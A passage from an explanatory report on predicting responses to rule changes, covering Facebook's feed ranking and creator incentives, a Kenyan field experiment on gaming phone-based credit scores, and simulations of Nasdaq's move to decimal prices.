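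BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. But Facebook's data scientists came to similar conclusions, and its researchers heard the same complaints from Taiwan and India. The size of the effect is unknown because Facebook changed the feed for everyone and left no comparison group. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages, for example, rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. Nieman Lab (2019) described Facebook as full of angry reactions and stories about abortion, religion and guns, but added that such stories might have increased without the change.

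The clickbait model predicts the direction of the shift correctly but does less well on its size, because with identical viewers it implies an all-or-nothing response. In the example, creators use no clickbait if a unit adds less than 0.1 points to the score, and as much as viewers will tolerate if it adds more. Raising the points for comments would have no effect if provoking people was already worthwhile for creators. The Polish party's move from 50% to 80% fits neither case. To predict a partial shift like this, a forecaster would need to know how parties and their audiences differ. The model also implies that quality rises along with clickbait. None of the internal documents measured quality directly, but many users told Facebook in surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had become worse.

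Facebook found a partial fix. Its ranking program had been boosting posts predicted to draw comments or long chains of reshares. In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it widely if that meant a substantial loss of interactions. Mechanism design starts by specifying what a rule should achieve, and the company had not settled this.

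### Experiments with live creators

The creator models described above were published between 2022 and 2024, so they explain Facebook's experience after the fact. Hron and colleagues open their paper with that example and propose that platforms use such models to audit a new ranking rule before introducing it. They demonstrated the audit with simulated creators and public data on film ratings and music listening.

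They also explain why platforms can't simply run an ordinary randomised test. Creators are hard to divide into separate groups, and they take time to adapt. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), a paper about LinkedIn's feed, adds that standard tests assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. If LinkedIn moves Ana's posts up, it has to move other people's down, and some of those people may be in the comparison group.

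*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) reports an experiment in which Facebook picked 2% of its producers at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. Compared with another random 2%, these producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but posted only 0.19% more. This doesn't mean that creators ignore incentives, because producers in the test got the extra reach whatever they posted and so had no reason to change their subject or tone. The 2018 ranking change, by contrast, rewarded particular kinds of post.

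In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a test that comes closer to the models. They began with a simulation of five creators and five viewers, one with average tastes and four with unusual ones. In the only equilibrium, each creator serves a different viewer. But the simulated creators didn't know the viewers' tastes, so they made small random changes to their content and kept those that increased their rewards. Two of them got stuck competing for the average viewer, and a third settled between two of the unusual viewers and pleased neither. When the platform halved the reward for serving the average viewer, the creators spread out and served all five viewers.

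The researchers then tried a related rule for three weeks on a large, unnamed short-video platform. They formed two test groups, each with a random 3% of creators and a random 3% of users. Users saw only videos by creators in their own group, which solved LinkedIn's problem. The platform normally considers only the 1% of new videos that best match a user's tastes. In the treated group, it considered more new videos for types of user who had recently become less likely to press "like".

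| Result in the treated group | Change |
|---|---|
| Likes per view | +1.13% |
| Views of new videos | +0.76% |
| Number of topics each user watched | +0.71% |
| Creators with over 1,000 followers active on a given day | +0.17% |
| Other creators active on a given day | +0.06% |

Yao and colleagues report statistical significance only for the results on viewers. They think many creators responded by making videos for neglected groups, but the study's design can't confirm this, since showing the same videos to different people could also have raised the number of likes. For the more popular creators, the change in activity was −0.2% in the first week, +0.24% in the second and +0.48% in the third. The researchers suggest three weeks were too short to see the full response.

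### Paying in reach or in money

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that can reward creators with more exposure, money, or both. When the platform uses exposure as a reward, it gives up views it could have used for something the viewer might prefer. In the model, the platform pays mainly highly able creators, once additional exposure becomes an inefficient way to reward them. When advertising earns more per view, the platform relies more on payments and recommends more accurately.

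The model matches the way TikTok and YouTube combine exposure with payment programmes, but because it explains existing practice, the match doesn't show how creators would respond to a new payment rule. According to the paper, payments can distort what people make and watch. In the clickbait example, adding $50 in cash to the $100 prize would raise creators' average spending by half, on tricks as well as quality, and leave the viewer's satisfaction at about zero. What counts as a view also matters more than the rate per view, since paying for engagement attracts the fake accounts that trouble music streaming.

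### Ranking programs that keep learning

All these models need a ranking rule that stays fixed long enough for creators to respond to it. Hron and colleagues assume a fixed program trained on past data and a fixed population of users. Real platforms retrain their programs on recent user behavior, which depends on what creators have recently made.

Suppose good cooking videos happen to have red thumbnails. The program learns to favour red thumbnails, and every cook starts to use them. Red thumbnails then no longer indicate quality, so the program stops favouring them after its next round of training, and creators look for another signal. This is Goodhart's law repeating itself, and like the bids at Overture, the cycle may never settle. An equilibrium calculated for the program in its first month would be out of date by the third.

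Creators who don't know the formula tend to copy whatever ranked highly before. *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems*, a review article, describes a contest in which students wrote texts to rank highly for given searches. The students saw only the rankings from earlier rounds, and they made their texts more like those of previous winners. This imitation is also an equilibrium strategy in the theory the article reviews. If a feed retrains on the copies, its model can wrongly treat the imitation as a change in what viewers want.

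A retrained program can also work against a platform's aims when creators do nothing. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo argues that the campaign revealed a strong demand for the promoted content that ordinary use would not have shown, and that the program learned to serve it. A forecast that treated the program as fixed would have missed this, even with a perfect model of the users.

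One option is to model the training procedure as the rule, since it changes less often than the rankings it produces. Wang, Xu and Li (2025) partly do this in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*. When a program estimates a user's tastes from few clicks, its engineers usually hold the estimates down to limit the effect of chance, a technique called regularisation. Wang and colleagues found that if creators respond to the estimates, the best setting is generally weaker than the one that works best on fixed content. The result held on film ratings and Amazon reviews, again with simulated creators. An engineer who tunes the program on last year's posts would therefore tend to regularise too strongly, although the model covers a single round of training and leaves out the feedback loop.

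Creators can adapt much more slowly than a platform updates its ranking. In the short-video test, the platform recalculated its weights every day, while the popular creators were still changing their behaviour in the third week.

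## Digital credit in Kenya: measuring what it costs to game a score

People in Kenya who want a bigger loan from a lending app have to work out what its scoring program rewards, as creators do when they want a better place in a feed. The app runs in the background on the borrower's phone and records calls, texts, movements and other habits. A program turns these records into a credit score, based on how earlier borrowers with similar habits repaid. By one 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind.

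Borrowers have noticed that their behavior affects how much they can borrow. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in a mobile money account. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025; published in the American Economic Review in 2026) recounts these cases as background to a field experiment in Kenya. The clickbait model in the previous section had to assume what a trick costs a creator. Björkegren and colleagues measured such costs, used them to build scoring rules, and tested the rules on people who were paid to beat them.

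### Choosing a rule with the reply in mind

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. A decision-maker publishes a rule for scoring or sorting people, who respond by changing their features (the recorded facts about them), which takes money or effort. The decision-maker should choose the rule that works best once people have responded to it, even if another rule fits the past data better. The marketplace badge in the introduction, with a threshold high enough to allow for some fake sales, is a simple example.

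Moritz Hardt and three co-authors analysed this problem as "strategic classification" in 2016. They showed that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, and gave a fast method that works when the cost of gaming takes certain forms. Strategic classification is one case of performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and co-authors used in 2020 for predictions that change the data they concern when people act on them.

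### Moving weight to habits that are harder to fake

Björkegren and colleagues use a linear rule, which multiplies each habit by a weight β and adds a constant α. Changing a habit by an amount a costs a person c × a²/2, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's example, so the person's best response is to change it by β/c. A standard method picks the α and β that minimise the average over past applicants of

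(right amount − α − β × natural habit)²

where the natural habit is what people do when nobody rewards it. The adjusted method instead minimises the average of

(right amount − α − β × (natural habit + β/c))²

The weight appears twice because it affects both the score and what people do to raise it.

Suppose a lender wants to lend each applicant exactly what they can repay. For people with no reason to game the score, that amount is a base plus $2.50 for each standard deviation of texting above the average and $1.50 for each standard deviation of calling. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ.) People who text a lot also tend to call a lot, with a correlation of 0.6. Half the applicants game the score, and the lender can't tell which half. For those who do, c is 5/6 for texts and 5 for calls, so texts are six times as easy to fake.

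Under the standard rule, a gamer adds 3 units of texting and 0.3 units of calling, which raises the loan by 3 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 1.50 = $7.95. The last column of the table shows the typical error, the square root of the average squared error.

| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Extra loan for a gamer | Typical error after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2.50 | $1.50 | $7.95 | $5.62 |
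| Standard, with the average gain from gaming deducted | $2.50 | $1.50 | $7.95 | $3.98 |
| Same loan for everybody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3.61 |
| Standard, calls only | $0 | $3.00 | $1.80 | $2.37 |
| Adjusted | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.61 |

The standard rule would be exact if nobody gamed it, but with gaming it does worse than ignoring the phone data. Deducting the average gain, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's example, doesn't solve the problem when applicants' gaming costs differ, because half of them then get about $4 too much and the other half about $4 too little.

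The adjusted rule puts less weight on texts, which the lender can no longer fully trust, and more on calls, which partly stand in for them. It beats the rule that drops texts because it keeps some weight on them, and they still carry information. It also deducts the average gain from gaming, $1.00, from everybody, so on average honest applicants get $1.00 less than they should and gamers get $1.00 more.

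Gaming does not always make a score less accurate. If the applicants who deserve larger loans are the ones who find gaming easy, gaming helps identify them, as it did when only reliable sellers padded their sales to get the badge. The adjusted method then tends to put more weight on habits that people can fake.

### Secrecy and retraining

Lenders and other companies usually keep the formula secret and retrain it on recent data. If the lender in the example starts with the standard rule and retrains, the new data contain many fake texts, so the weight on texts drops to $0.38 and the weight on calls rises to $2.63. The typical error falls to $1.88. Applicants now have little reason to fake texts, so texts look reliable again in the next round of data. The lender raises the weight on texts to $2.40, and the error jumps to $4.56. With further retraining, the error ends up alternating between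 about $1.80 and $4.10.

This example has a fixed point, a rule that retraining would leave unchanged. It has weights of $1.23 and $2.00 and an error of $1.68, but a lender who starts from the standard rule never reaches it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies such fixed points and shows why a designer can do better by committing to rely less on the data than seems justified.

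The adjusted rule requires that commitment. If the lender adopts weights of $1.00 and $2.00 and later runs the standard method on the resulting data, the method gives a higher weight on texts, $1.54 instead of $1.00. Adopting the new weight would give applicants a reason to fake more texts, so it would turn out to be wrong.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with the costs they measured in Kenya. Retrained rules came close to the adjusted ones after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for rules that predicted income, but rules that predicted intelligence ended up worse than they would have been without any retraining.

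Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Björkegren and colleagues add in their 2023 draft that a company that relies on retraining learns about gaming only from its own bad decisions. This may be tolerable when the stakes are low but dangerous in finance.

### Measuring the costs in Nairobi

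The researchers worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to recruit 1,557 smartphone owners. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and wifi connections. Because financial regulations kept the team from making real loans, they paid people according to how the app scored them on a characteristic such as income. The average payout was a few dollars a week, similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time.

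Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new challenge. In the first phase, which lasted 19 weeks, about a third of participants each week received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. The app offered the others a reward for one habit, choosing both the habit and the amount at random. One challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings, about 12 US cents, for every incoming call. A few challenges deducted money instead.

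The researchers estimated c for each habit by comparing the same people's behaviour under different rewards. The last column of the table is β/c.

| Habit | Estimated cost c | Extra actions a week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |
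| Making the average call a second longer | 3.1 million | almost none |

The 2023 draft had already found that texts were easier to fake than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. The estimates for individual habits are imprecise. For example, in a direct comparison, paying people 1 cent per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming 9% easier than others. Causes the researchers couldn't observe produced much larger differences, and the most skilled tenth of participants found gaming at least twice as easy as the least skilled tenth.

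Rewarding one habit sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The method can in principle account for such links, but most of the estimates were too noisy, so the researchers set those to zero.

### What it cost to publish the rule

From November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. All participants learned what the app was predicting, and some also saw the exact formula and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. The researchers assigned the standard and adjusted rules at random, and limited each rule to three habits so that people could read it on a small screen.

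For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call and 0.07 cents per incoming text, and deducted 0.40 cents per outgoing text. The adjusted rule paid 0.54 cents per call, deducted 0.11 cents per outgoing text and 0.12 cents per evening text, and did not count incoming texts.

Among participants who saw the formula, the average change was in the direction it rewarded for about 75% of the combinations of rule and habit, though few of these changes were statistically significant. Among those who had to guess the formula, the figure was 39%.

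The next table gives the typical error in dollars, averaged over eight characteristics that included income, intelligence, marital status and technical skills. The error is the difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual characteristics.

| | Standard rules | Adjusted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Forecast for a published formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |
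| Actual result, secret formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual result, published formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the formula raised the error of the standard rules by 23%. If a lender switched to adjusted rules and published them, its error would be 9.3% higher than with secret standard rules and 11% higher than with secret adjusted rules. The 2023 draft put the losses at 17% and 6%.

The forecast for the adjusted rules was close, but the model greatly overestimated how much people would game the standard ones. In the online appendix to the published version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules prone to gaming, and that a lender may not need precise cost estimates to benefit from it.

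The size of the advantage is uncertain. Errors were large under every rule, since phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. For income alone, the published adjusted rule beat the published standard rule by $0.19, which could easily be chance. Across all eight characteristics, the difference was $0.51 and statistically significant. But the researchers had chosen characteristics partly because the two kinds of rule differed for them, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. The advantage would probably be smaller for a characteristic picked at random.

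Some participants might also have learned to game a habit in the first phase, when the app paid them for it, so the appendix reports a check that excludes them. The published adjusted rules still beat the published standard ones, with errors of $4.11 and $4.68. However, both types of rule now had lower errors when published than when secret ($4.41 for adjusted and $5.12 for standard), so publication did not measurably increase error in this group. The secret-formula figures are noisy in this smaller sample, which makes the 23% less certain than its small standard error suggests.

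### Using the method elsewhere

These costs were measured for phone habits in Nairobi in 2019, so a lender in another country, or a marketplace that scores its sellers, would have to measure its own. It could do this while using its current rule, by slightly varying the weights for randomly chosen people. The Nairobi participants took part for weeks, while loan applicants may apply only once. But the average estimates hardly changed when the researchers kept just one rewarded week per person.

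Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than measuring them. The researchers surveyed 171 people, including 13 experts, about how much a typical Kenyan would change each habit for a given reward. The answers implied costs between 3.8 and 5.9 for the main habits in the scoring rules, while the measured costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. Respondents knew far too little about how easily people could fake texts. In a simulation, a rule based on their guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with the measured costs for income, but none for intelligence. A lender could also estimate some costs from market prices, such as the price of a call, and could then expect more fake calls when calls become cheaper.

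Participants in Nairobi could earn at most about $10 a week. This was in one respect a stronger incentive than a real loan of the same size, because they could keep the money. But the fraudster in the Bloomberg story stood to gain $30,000 and prepared for months, whereas participants faced each rule for about a week. Secrecy held up well over that time, but the experiment doesn't show how long it would last against someone with 30 SIM cards.

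Participants also received different challenges, so they had little chance to learn from one another. Borrowers who all use the same app for months can share what works. One survey respondent said that if a reward for talking exceeded the price of a call, they would ring a friend and "put our phones down with the line open for the entire day".

Accuracy suffers most while some applicants know a trick and others don't, as the example with the two habits shows. Suppose the gamers share a program that fakes calls at a tenth of the old cost. Under the adjusted rule, each of them would gain $9.20 instead of $2.00, and the typical error would rise from $1.61 to $5.98. The lender measured the costs correctly, but they fell after the rule took effect. If every applicant instead learned the original tricks equally well, the lender could deduct $2.00 from everybody, and the error would fall to $1.26.

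### When gaming is real improvement

So far changes in behaviour have counted as noise, but the lender may want some of them. The 2023 draft gives the example of exams, which make students study and learn. Similarly, if a score rewards savings and borrowers save more to get a bigger loan, they may become better able to repay it. In that case, reducing the weight on savings because borrowers respond to it would discourage a useful habit.

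Whether that objection holds depends on whether the behaviour changes the outcome the lender cares about. Suppose a score adds $2.00 to the loan for each unit of savings, and Ana raises her balance by 2 units, so her loan grows by $4.00. If she borrowed the money from her cousin for a day, she can repay no more than before, and the loan is $4.00 too large. If she saved the money herself and each unit lets her repay $1.50 more, the loan is only $1.00 too large and Ana is better off. The app may record the same balance in both cases.

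Computer scientists including Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have proposed rules that use only features with a causal effect on the outcome, so that people who want a better score have to improve the outcome itself. These rules lose some accuracy because they exclude habits that can help predict repayment without causing it. A lender that cares about borrowers' welfare as well as its own forecasts may accept that loss.

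The method tested in Kenya assumes that the right amount for each person stays fixed when they change their behavior. This suits the experiment, since sending fewer texts for a week doesn't change a person's intelligence or marital status. It is a stronger assumption for real credit, because saving more might make someone more likely to repay. A lender could test this by rewarding randomly chosen borrowers for saving and checking whether they repay more often than the others.

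## Nasdaq: simulating smaller price steps before they came in

Björkegren and colleagues tested their scoring rules on paid participants before any lender used them. In the late 1990s, Nasdaq, the American electronic stock market, faced a rule change that was harder to test on a few people, because everyone who trades a share affects its price. It paid for a computer model of its market instead.

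In 1997, Nasdaq cut its smallest price step, known as the tick, from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth, or 6.25 cents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later made the exchanges switch to decimal prices, which reduced the tick to one cent in 2001. According to Mondo Visione's *Nasdaq To Complete Decimalization On Monday* (2001), Nasdaq converted 14 stocks on 12 March and about 200 more securities on 26 March, and planned to convert the rest on 9 April.

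### Dealers, spreads and ticks

Most trading on Nasdaq went through dealers, also called market makers. A dealer posts two prices, a bid at which they will buy and a higher ask at which they will sell. The difference is the spread, which pays dealers for being ready to trade at any time. If a dealer bids $10.00 and asks $10.125, then buys 100 shares from one investor and sells 100 to another at those prices, they earn $12.50.

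The spread can't be narrower than one tick. If competition between dealers would otherwise push it down to 3 cents, a tick of 6.25 cents keeps it at 6.25 cents. A smaller tick could therefore make trading cheaper, especially for people who buy a few hundred shares.

A smaller tick also makes it cheaper to jump ahead of somebody else's order. Suppose a customer has asked a dealer to buy 100 shares at $10. The dealer may buy shares on their own account first, but only by paying at least one tick more. Unger (2001), then the SEC's acting chair, gave the US Senate the figures in *The Effects of Decimalization on the Securities Markets*. The dealer pays $1,006.25 for the 100 shares when the tick is a sixteenth of a dollar and $1,001 when it is a cent, so the cost of stepping ahead falls by 84%, from $6.25 to $1.

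*Securities Markets* (2005), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the risk falls as well. Suppose a pension fund has an order to buy 15,000 shares at $10.00, and Ben jumps ahead of it and buys 100. If the price rises, he sells them at, say, $10.125. If it looks likely to fall, he quickly sells them to the fund for $10.00.

| | Tick of 6.25 cents | Tick of 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
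| Ben pays per share | $10.0625 | $10.01 |
| His gain per share if the price rises | 6.25 cents | 11.5 cents |
| His loss per share if he sells to the fund | 6.25 cents | 1 cent |
| Chance of a rise at which he breaks even | 50% | 8% |

The fund still hasn't bought its shares, and may have to raise its bid. Large investors can protect themselves by hiding their orders or splitting them up, but then other traders see less of the real demand. The economist Lawrence Harris predicted in 1997 that smaller ticks would lead to more stepping ahead and fewer shares on display.

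### A market in a computer

CIO Insight's *Case Study* (2003) describes how the model came about. In 1998 Nasdaq's president, Alfred Berkeley, was worried about soaring share prices and hired BiosGroup, a Santa Fe consultancy, to find a way to stop the bubble from growing. BiosGroup never gave him one, but the SEC's plan to cut the tick gave the model another use.

In *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, Outkin describes the simulated market that he and his colleagues used. In it, investors and dealers trade a single share, whose true value the program moves up and down at random. Investors know this value only roughly. Some buy when the price is below their estimate, and others mainly follow price trends. Dealers learn about the value by watching what investors buy and sell.

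The researchers programmed some strategies by hand and let other agents learn theirs by trial and error, as some pricing programs on online marketplaces do. When a dealer or investor goes bankrupt, the program replaces it and chooses the replacement's strategy by evolutionary selection. The simulated dealers could therefore find strategies that nobody had yet used on Nasdaq. This partly answers Lucas's objection that behaviour under an old rule is a poor guide to behaviour under a new one.

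A round of trading might go as follows. The numbers are invented, and Ana and Ben are both dealers.

1. The program raises the share's true value from $20.00 to $20.10.
2. Investors receive rough estimates of the new value. Cleo's estimate is $20.20.
3. Ana bids $19.95 and asks $20.05, and is ready to trade 1,000 shares. Ben undercuts her by one tick and asks $20.04, but offers only 100 shares.
4. Cleo compares the best ask with her estimate and orders 500 shares.
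5. The program applies the exchange's rules. Cleo gets 100 shares from Ben and 400 from Ana.
6. Ana notices that she is selling more than she is buying, which suggests that the share is worth more than she thought. She raises her bid to $19.99 and her ask to $20.09.
7. Dealers who learn compare their profits with what they earned from earlier choices, and the program replaces anyone who has gone bankrupt.

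The actual program is less orderly, because agents act at different speeds and a change in their situation can prompt them to act early.

The researchers called strategies like Ben's parasitic. He takes some of Ana's business but does little to help large investors trade. She also learns less about the market, because she receives fewer orders. That may be why such strategies interfered with price discovery, the process by which the market price comes to reflect what a share is worth. The researchers could measure this exactly because they knew the true value in the simulation. Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, reports that parasitic strategies made prices track the true value less well as the tick shrank.

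### Fitting the model to real dealers

Nasdaq gave the researchers trading records that identified the dealers in each trade, which outsiders rarely see. To calibrate the model, they first adjusted it until the simulated trade sizes, volumes and prices were distributed much like the real ones, then tried to reproduce the behaviour of individual dealers. For example, a modeller might guess that a dealer raises both quotes by one tick after three purchases in a row, and check how many of the dealer's actual quote changes this rule explains. Outkin reports that some quite simple rules reproduced real dealers' strategies with a precision of 60% to 70%.

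The simulation also produced patterns that the researchers had not built in. Very large price changes were more common than a bell curve would imply, as they are in real markets. Some spread sizes were much more common than others, which the researchers called spread clustering. In 1994, economists had pointed to clustering as a sign that Nasdaq dealers were colluding, and an SEC investigation had followed. The simulated dealers did not collude, so clustering alone doesn't prove collusion.

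One simulated dealer learned how wide a spread to set. It was the most profitable dealer in many circumstances, but not when prices were very volatile or when it faced tough parasites.

### Six forecasts and their outcomes

The team presented early results at a conference in March 2000, a year before the change. *Validation*, a chapter of Darley and Outkin's 2007 book on the model, compares six forecasts with what happened. Outkin later counted all of them as correct except the one about volume.

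Much of the evidence comes from Nasdaq's own study for the SEC, which compared the two weeks before 9 April 2001 with the two weeks after. The table takes that study's results from Outkin, GAO and PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001), and adds later evidence.

| Forecast | Nasdaq's 2001 study | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price discovery will get worse | Shares on display at the best prices fell by two thirds, but volatility was steady | Price swings within the day became smaller | Unclear |
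| Volume will rise by 15% to 600% | Up 1% | Up about 10% from 2000 to 2001, then back down | Wrong |
| The effect on investors' wealth will be ambiguous | Spreads halved for small orders but fell only 3.8% for very large ones | Large investors' trading costs also fell, by 30% to 53% | Hard to test |
| Dealers' strategies will change suddenly | | In a survey, over three quarters of traders had changed strategy | Change confirmed, suddenness not |
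| Spread clustering may become more frequent | Quotes clustered at certain prices | Many prices ended in 0 or 5, but fewer as time went on | Partly supported |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | More stepping ahead of customers' orders, especially on electronic networks that match investors directly | Many traders reported the same to GAO | Correct in direction |

The survey of traders is from PLANSPONSOR's *Decimalization Impacts Trading Strategies*. Outkin thinks the evidence unambiguously supports the forecast about dealers' strategies. He and his colleagues had seen a sudden shift in the data from the 1997 cut in tick size.

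He calls the evidence on price discovery strong but indirect. With fewer shares on display, traders know less about supply and demand. But Gibson, Singh and Yerramilli (2003) cite research that found fewer shares on offer after the change and no harm to the usual measures of how well orders were carried out. GAO cites a study of about 120,000 large Nasdaq orders, which found that the proportion of each order that dealers filled rose from 78% to 81%. None of these studies can measure what the simulation measured, because nobody knows the true value of a real share.

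The forecast about investors' wealth is hard to prove wrong, because average wealth in the simulation sometimes fell, but by too little to rule out chance. In the real market, small investors clearly gained, as the spread on orders of 100 to 499 shares fell from 8.1 to 4 cents.

The list of six has no forecast for the average spread, though spreads were the most important result of the reform. Nasdaq found that the average quoted spread fell from 7.8 to 3.8 cents. Economists often prefer the effective spread, which is twice the distance between the price an investor gets and the midpoint between the best bid and ask. It fell by 46% in Nasdaq's study and 59% in GAO's comparison of 2000 with the years up to 2004. Bessembinder (2003), in *Trade Execution Costs and Market Quality after Decimalization*, found a 54% fall for 300 Nasdaq stocks between January 2001 and the following spring and summer.

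The researchers also concluded from the simulation that dealers would still make money after the change. But large brokerage firms' revenue from dealing in Nasdaq shares fell from about $9 billion in 2000 to $2.5 billion in 2004, and the number of Nasdaq dealers fell from 491 to 258. One firm told GAO that it had made no profit on this business for three years and continued only to offer customers a full service. The smaller tick was only one cause, since share prices had also collapsed and electronic networks were taking business from dealers. Still, losing almost half the dealers was a large change to the market, and the forecasts did not include it.

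### A rival simulation with a number

Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka (2004), in *Tick size and spreads*, forecast the change in the average spread. They wrote after Nasdaq had switched to smaller price steps but before they had data on the effect.

They simulated trading in four real Nasdaq stocks priced between $7 and $96. Dealers in their model narrowed their spreads when they received fewer orders than average. The researchers ran the simulation 15 times for each combination of stock, market mood (bullish, volatile or bearish) and tick size, with seven ticks between 50 cents and one cent. For each stock and mood, they then fitted a straight line to the results,

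spread = k × tick + d

and used the lines to make their forecast. On average, the spread would fall by 7.91%. The individual results ranged from a fall of 15.51% to a rise of 2.82%.

They had checked the method on the 1997 cut in tick size. For stocks priced above $10, the lines implied that spreads would fall by 13.7%, and two studies of actual prices had found falls of 10.9% and 14.7%. But in 2001 Nasdaq's average quoted spread fell by 50.8%, more than six times the fall they had forecast for 2001.

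The problem lies largely in the straight lines. The next table shows the simulated spreads in a bullish market.

| Stock | Starting price | Spread with a tick of 6.25 cents | Spread with a tick of 1 cent | Simulated change | Change according to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm | $7 | 9.7 cents | 4.5 cents | −54% | −4% |
| Cisco | $18 | 11.7 cents | 15.9 cents | +36% | −10% |
| Juniper | $44 | 34.8 cents | 3.1 cents | −91% | −15% |
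| Genzyme | $96 | 74.6 cents | 5.9 cents | −92% | −15% |

Genzyme's simulated spread hardly changed when the tick went from 12.5 to 6.25 cents, then fell sharply once the tick was below about 3 cents. A straight line can't fit that pattern. The check against 1997 didn't reveal this because it didn't involve ticks that small. In seven of the twelve fitted lines, the tick had no statistically significant effect on the spread.

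Across all four stocks and three moods, the simulated spreads fell by 52% on average, almost exactly the real figure. The match is probably partly luck, because the average combines falls of more than 90% with a rise for Cisco, while real spreads on the most active stocks fell by up to 71%. A spread of 75 cents on Genzyme is also implausibly wide for a market where the average was about 8 cents. But anyone who had looked directly at the simulated spreads would have expected a much larger effect than the one in the published forecast.

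### How much the Nasdaq forecasts were worth

Loistl and colleagues gave a precise number that turned out wrong. Five of the six BiosGroup forecasts gave only a direction or a tendency, so they could not be proved wrong as clearly. Someone who answered six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get at least five right about 11% of the time, and people who knew the market could do better. Darley and Outkin also judged the outcomes themselves, and a stricter judge could reasonably count only the forecast about parasites as a clear success.

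The only numerical forecast implied an average daily volume of between 2 billion and 12.3 billion shares, based on Nasdaq's 2000 average of about 1.75 billion. That range was too wide for planning computer capacity, and the actual 2001 average, 1.92 billion, fell below it. Falling share prices may have held volume down that year, and the four weeks in Nasdaq's study may have been too short for new strategies to add much trading.

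The model may still be useful to a regulator, who may care less about exact volumes than about which kinds of behaviour a rule will encourage. The researchers predicted that jumping ahead of other people's orders would become more profitable, and traders did it more soon after the change. In 2005 the SEC banned a related practice, quoting shares priced at $1 or more in fractions of a cent, after GAO had found that such quotes led to more jumping ahead. Berkeley, by then Nasdaq's vice chairman, said the model "had predictive power" and had shown him which issues to watch.

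Harris had already given this warning in 1997, based on reasoning about traders' incentives. The simulation added a way to test how the harm depended on the number of parasites and the size of the tick. It did not show whether the harm would outweigh the benefit of narrower spreads. An SEC official told GAO that stepping ahead had become more common but had not cancelled out the benefits of decimal prices.

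Undercutting may not always be harmful either. *Sub Penny and Queue Jumping* examines traders who beat publicly displayed orders by less than a cent, and finds that this practice is associated with better conditions in the public market, especially for large companies. It also finds that the practice is less common where there is more high-frequency trading, in which computers trade at great speed. Outkin had cited the rise of high-frequency trading as further support for his team's forecasts, saying that people often associate it with predatory behaviour.

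He acknowledges in his 2019 talk that people can respond to a new rule in ways a model leaves out. They can stop trading, move to another market, lobby the regulator or set up their own trading venue. Several of these things happened after 2001. Some dealers left, others began to charge commissions, and large investors relied more on electronic networks and programs that split up their orders. One money manager told GAO that trading had changed from looking for a few large trades to collecting many small ones.

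Newer simulations have not settled how smaller ticks affect a market. In *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality*, Lussange and Gutkin (2023) simulated traders who learn by trial and error, and calibrated their model to 642 London stocks. In their model, smaller ticks widened spreads and made prices more volatile, the opposite of what GAO found for Nasdaq after 2001. They cite an SEC experiment from 2016 to 2018 in support, but that experiment tested larger ticks.

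Toner (2023), in *MITRE's Comment letter to the SEC*, describes the Nasdaq model as a success and urges the SEC to run simulations before it changes its rules. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had simulated trading in a share priced at about $100, with ticks from 5 cents down to a tenth of a cent. The tick size made little difference, but the traders' strategies mattered a lot. The spread averaged about $1.14 with one simple type of trader and $0.35 with a better-informed type. A tick of a few cents barely restricts spreads that wide. Toner also notes that these traders could not adapt their strategies to a new tick, and that modelling this might take further research.

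## Online marketplaces: pricing algorithms as simulated sellers

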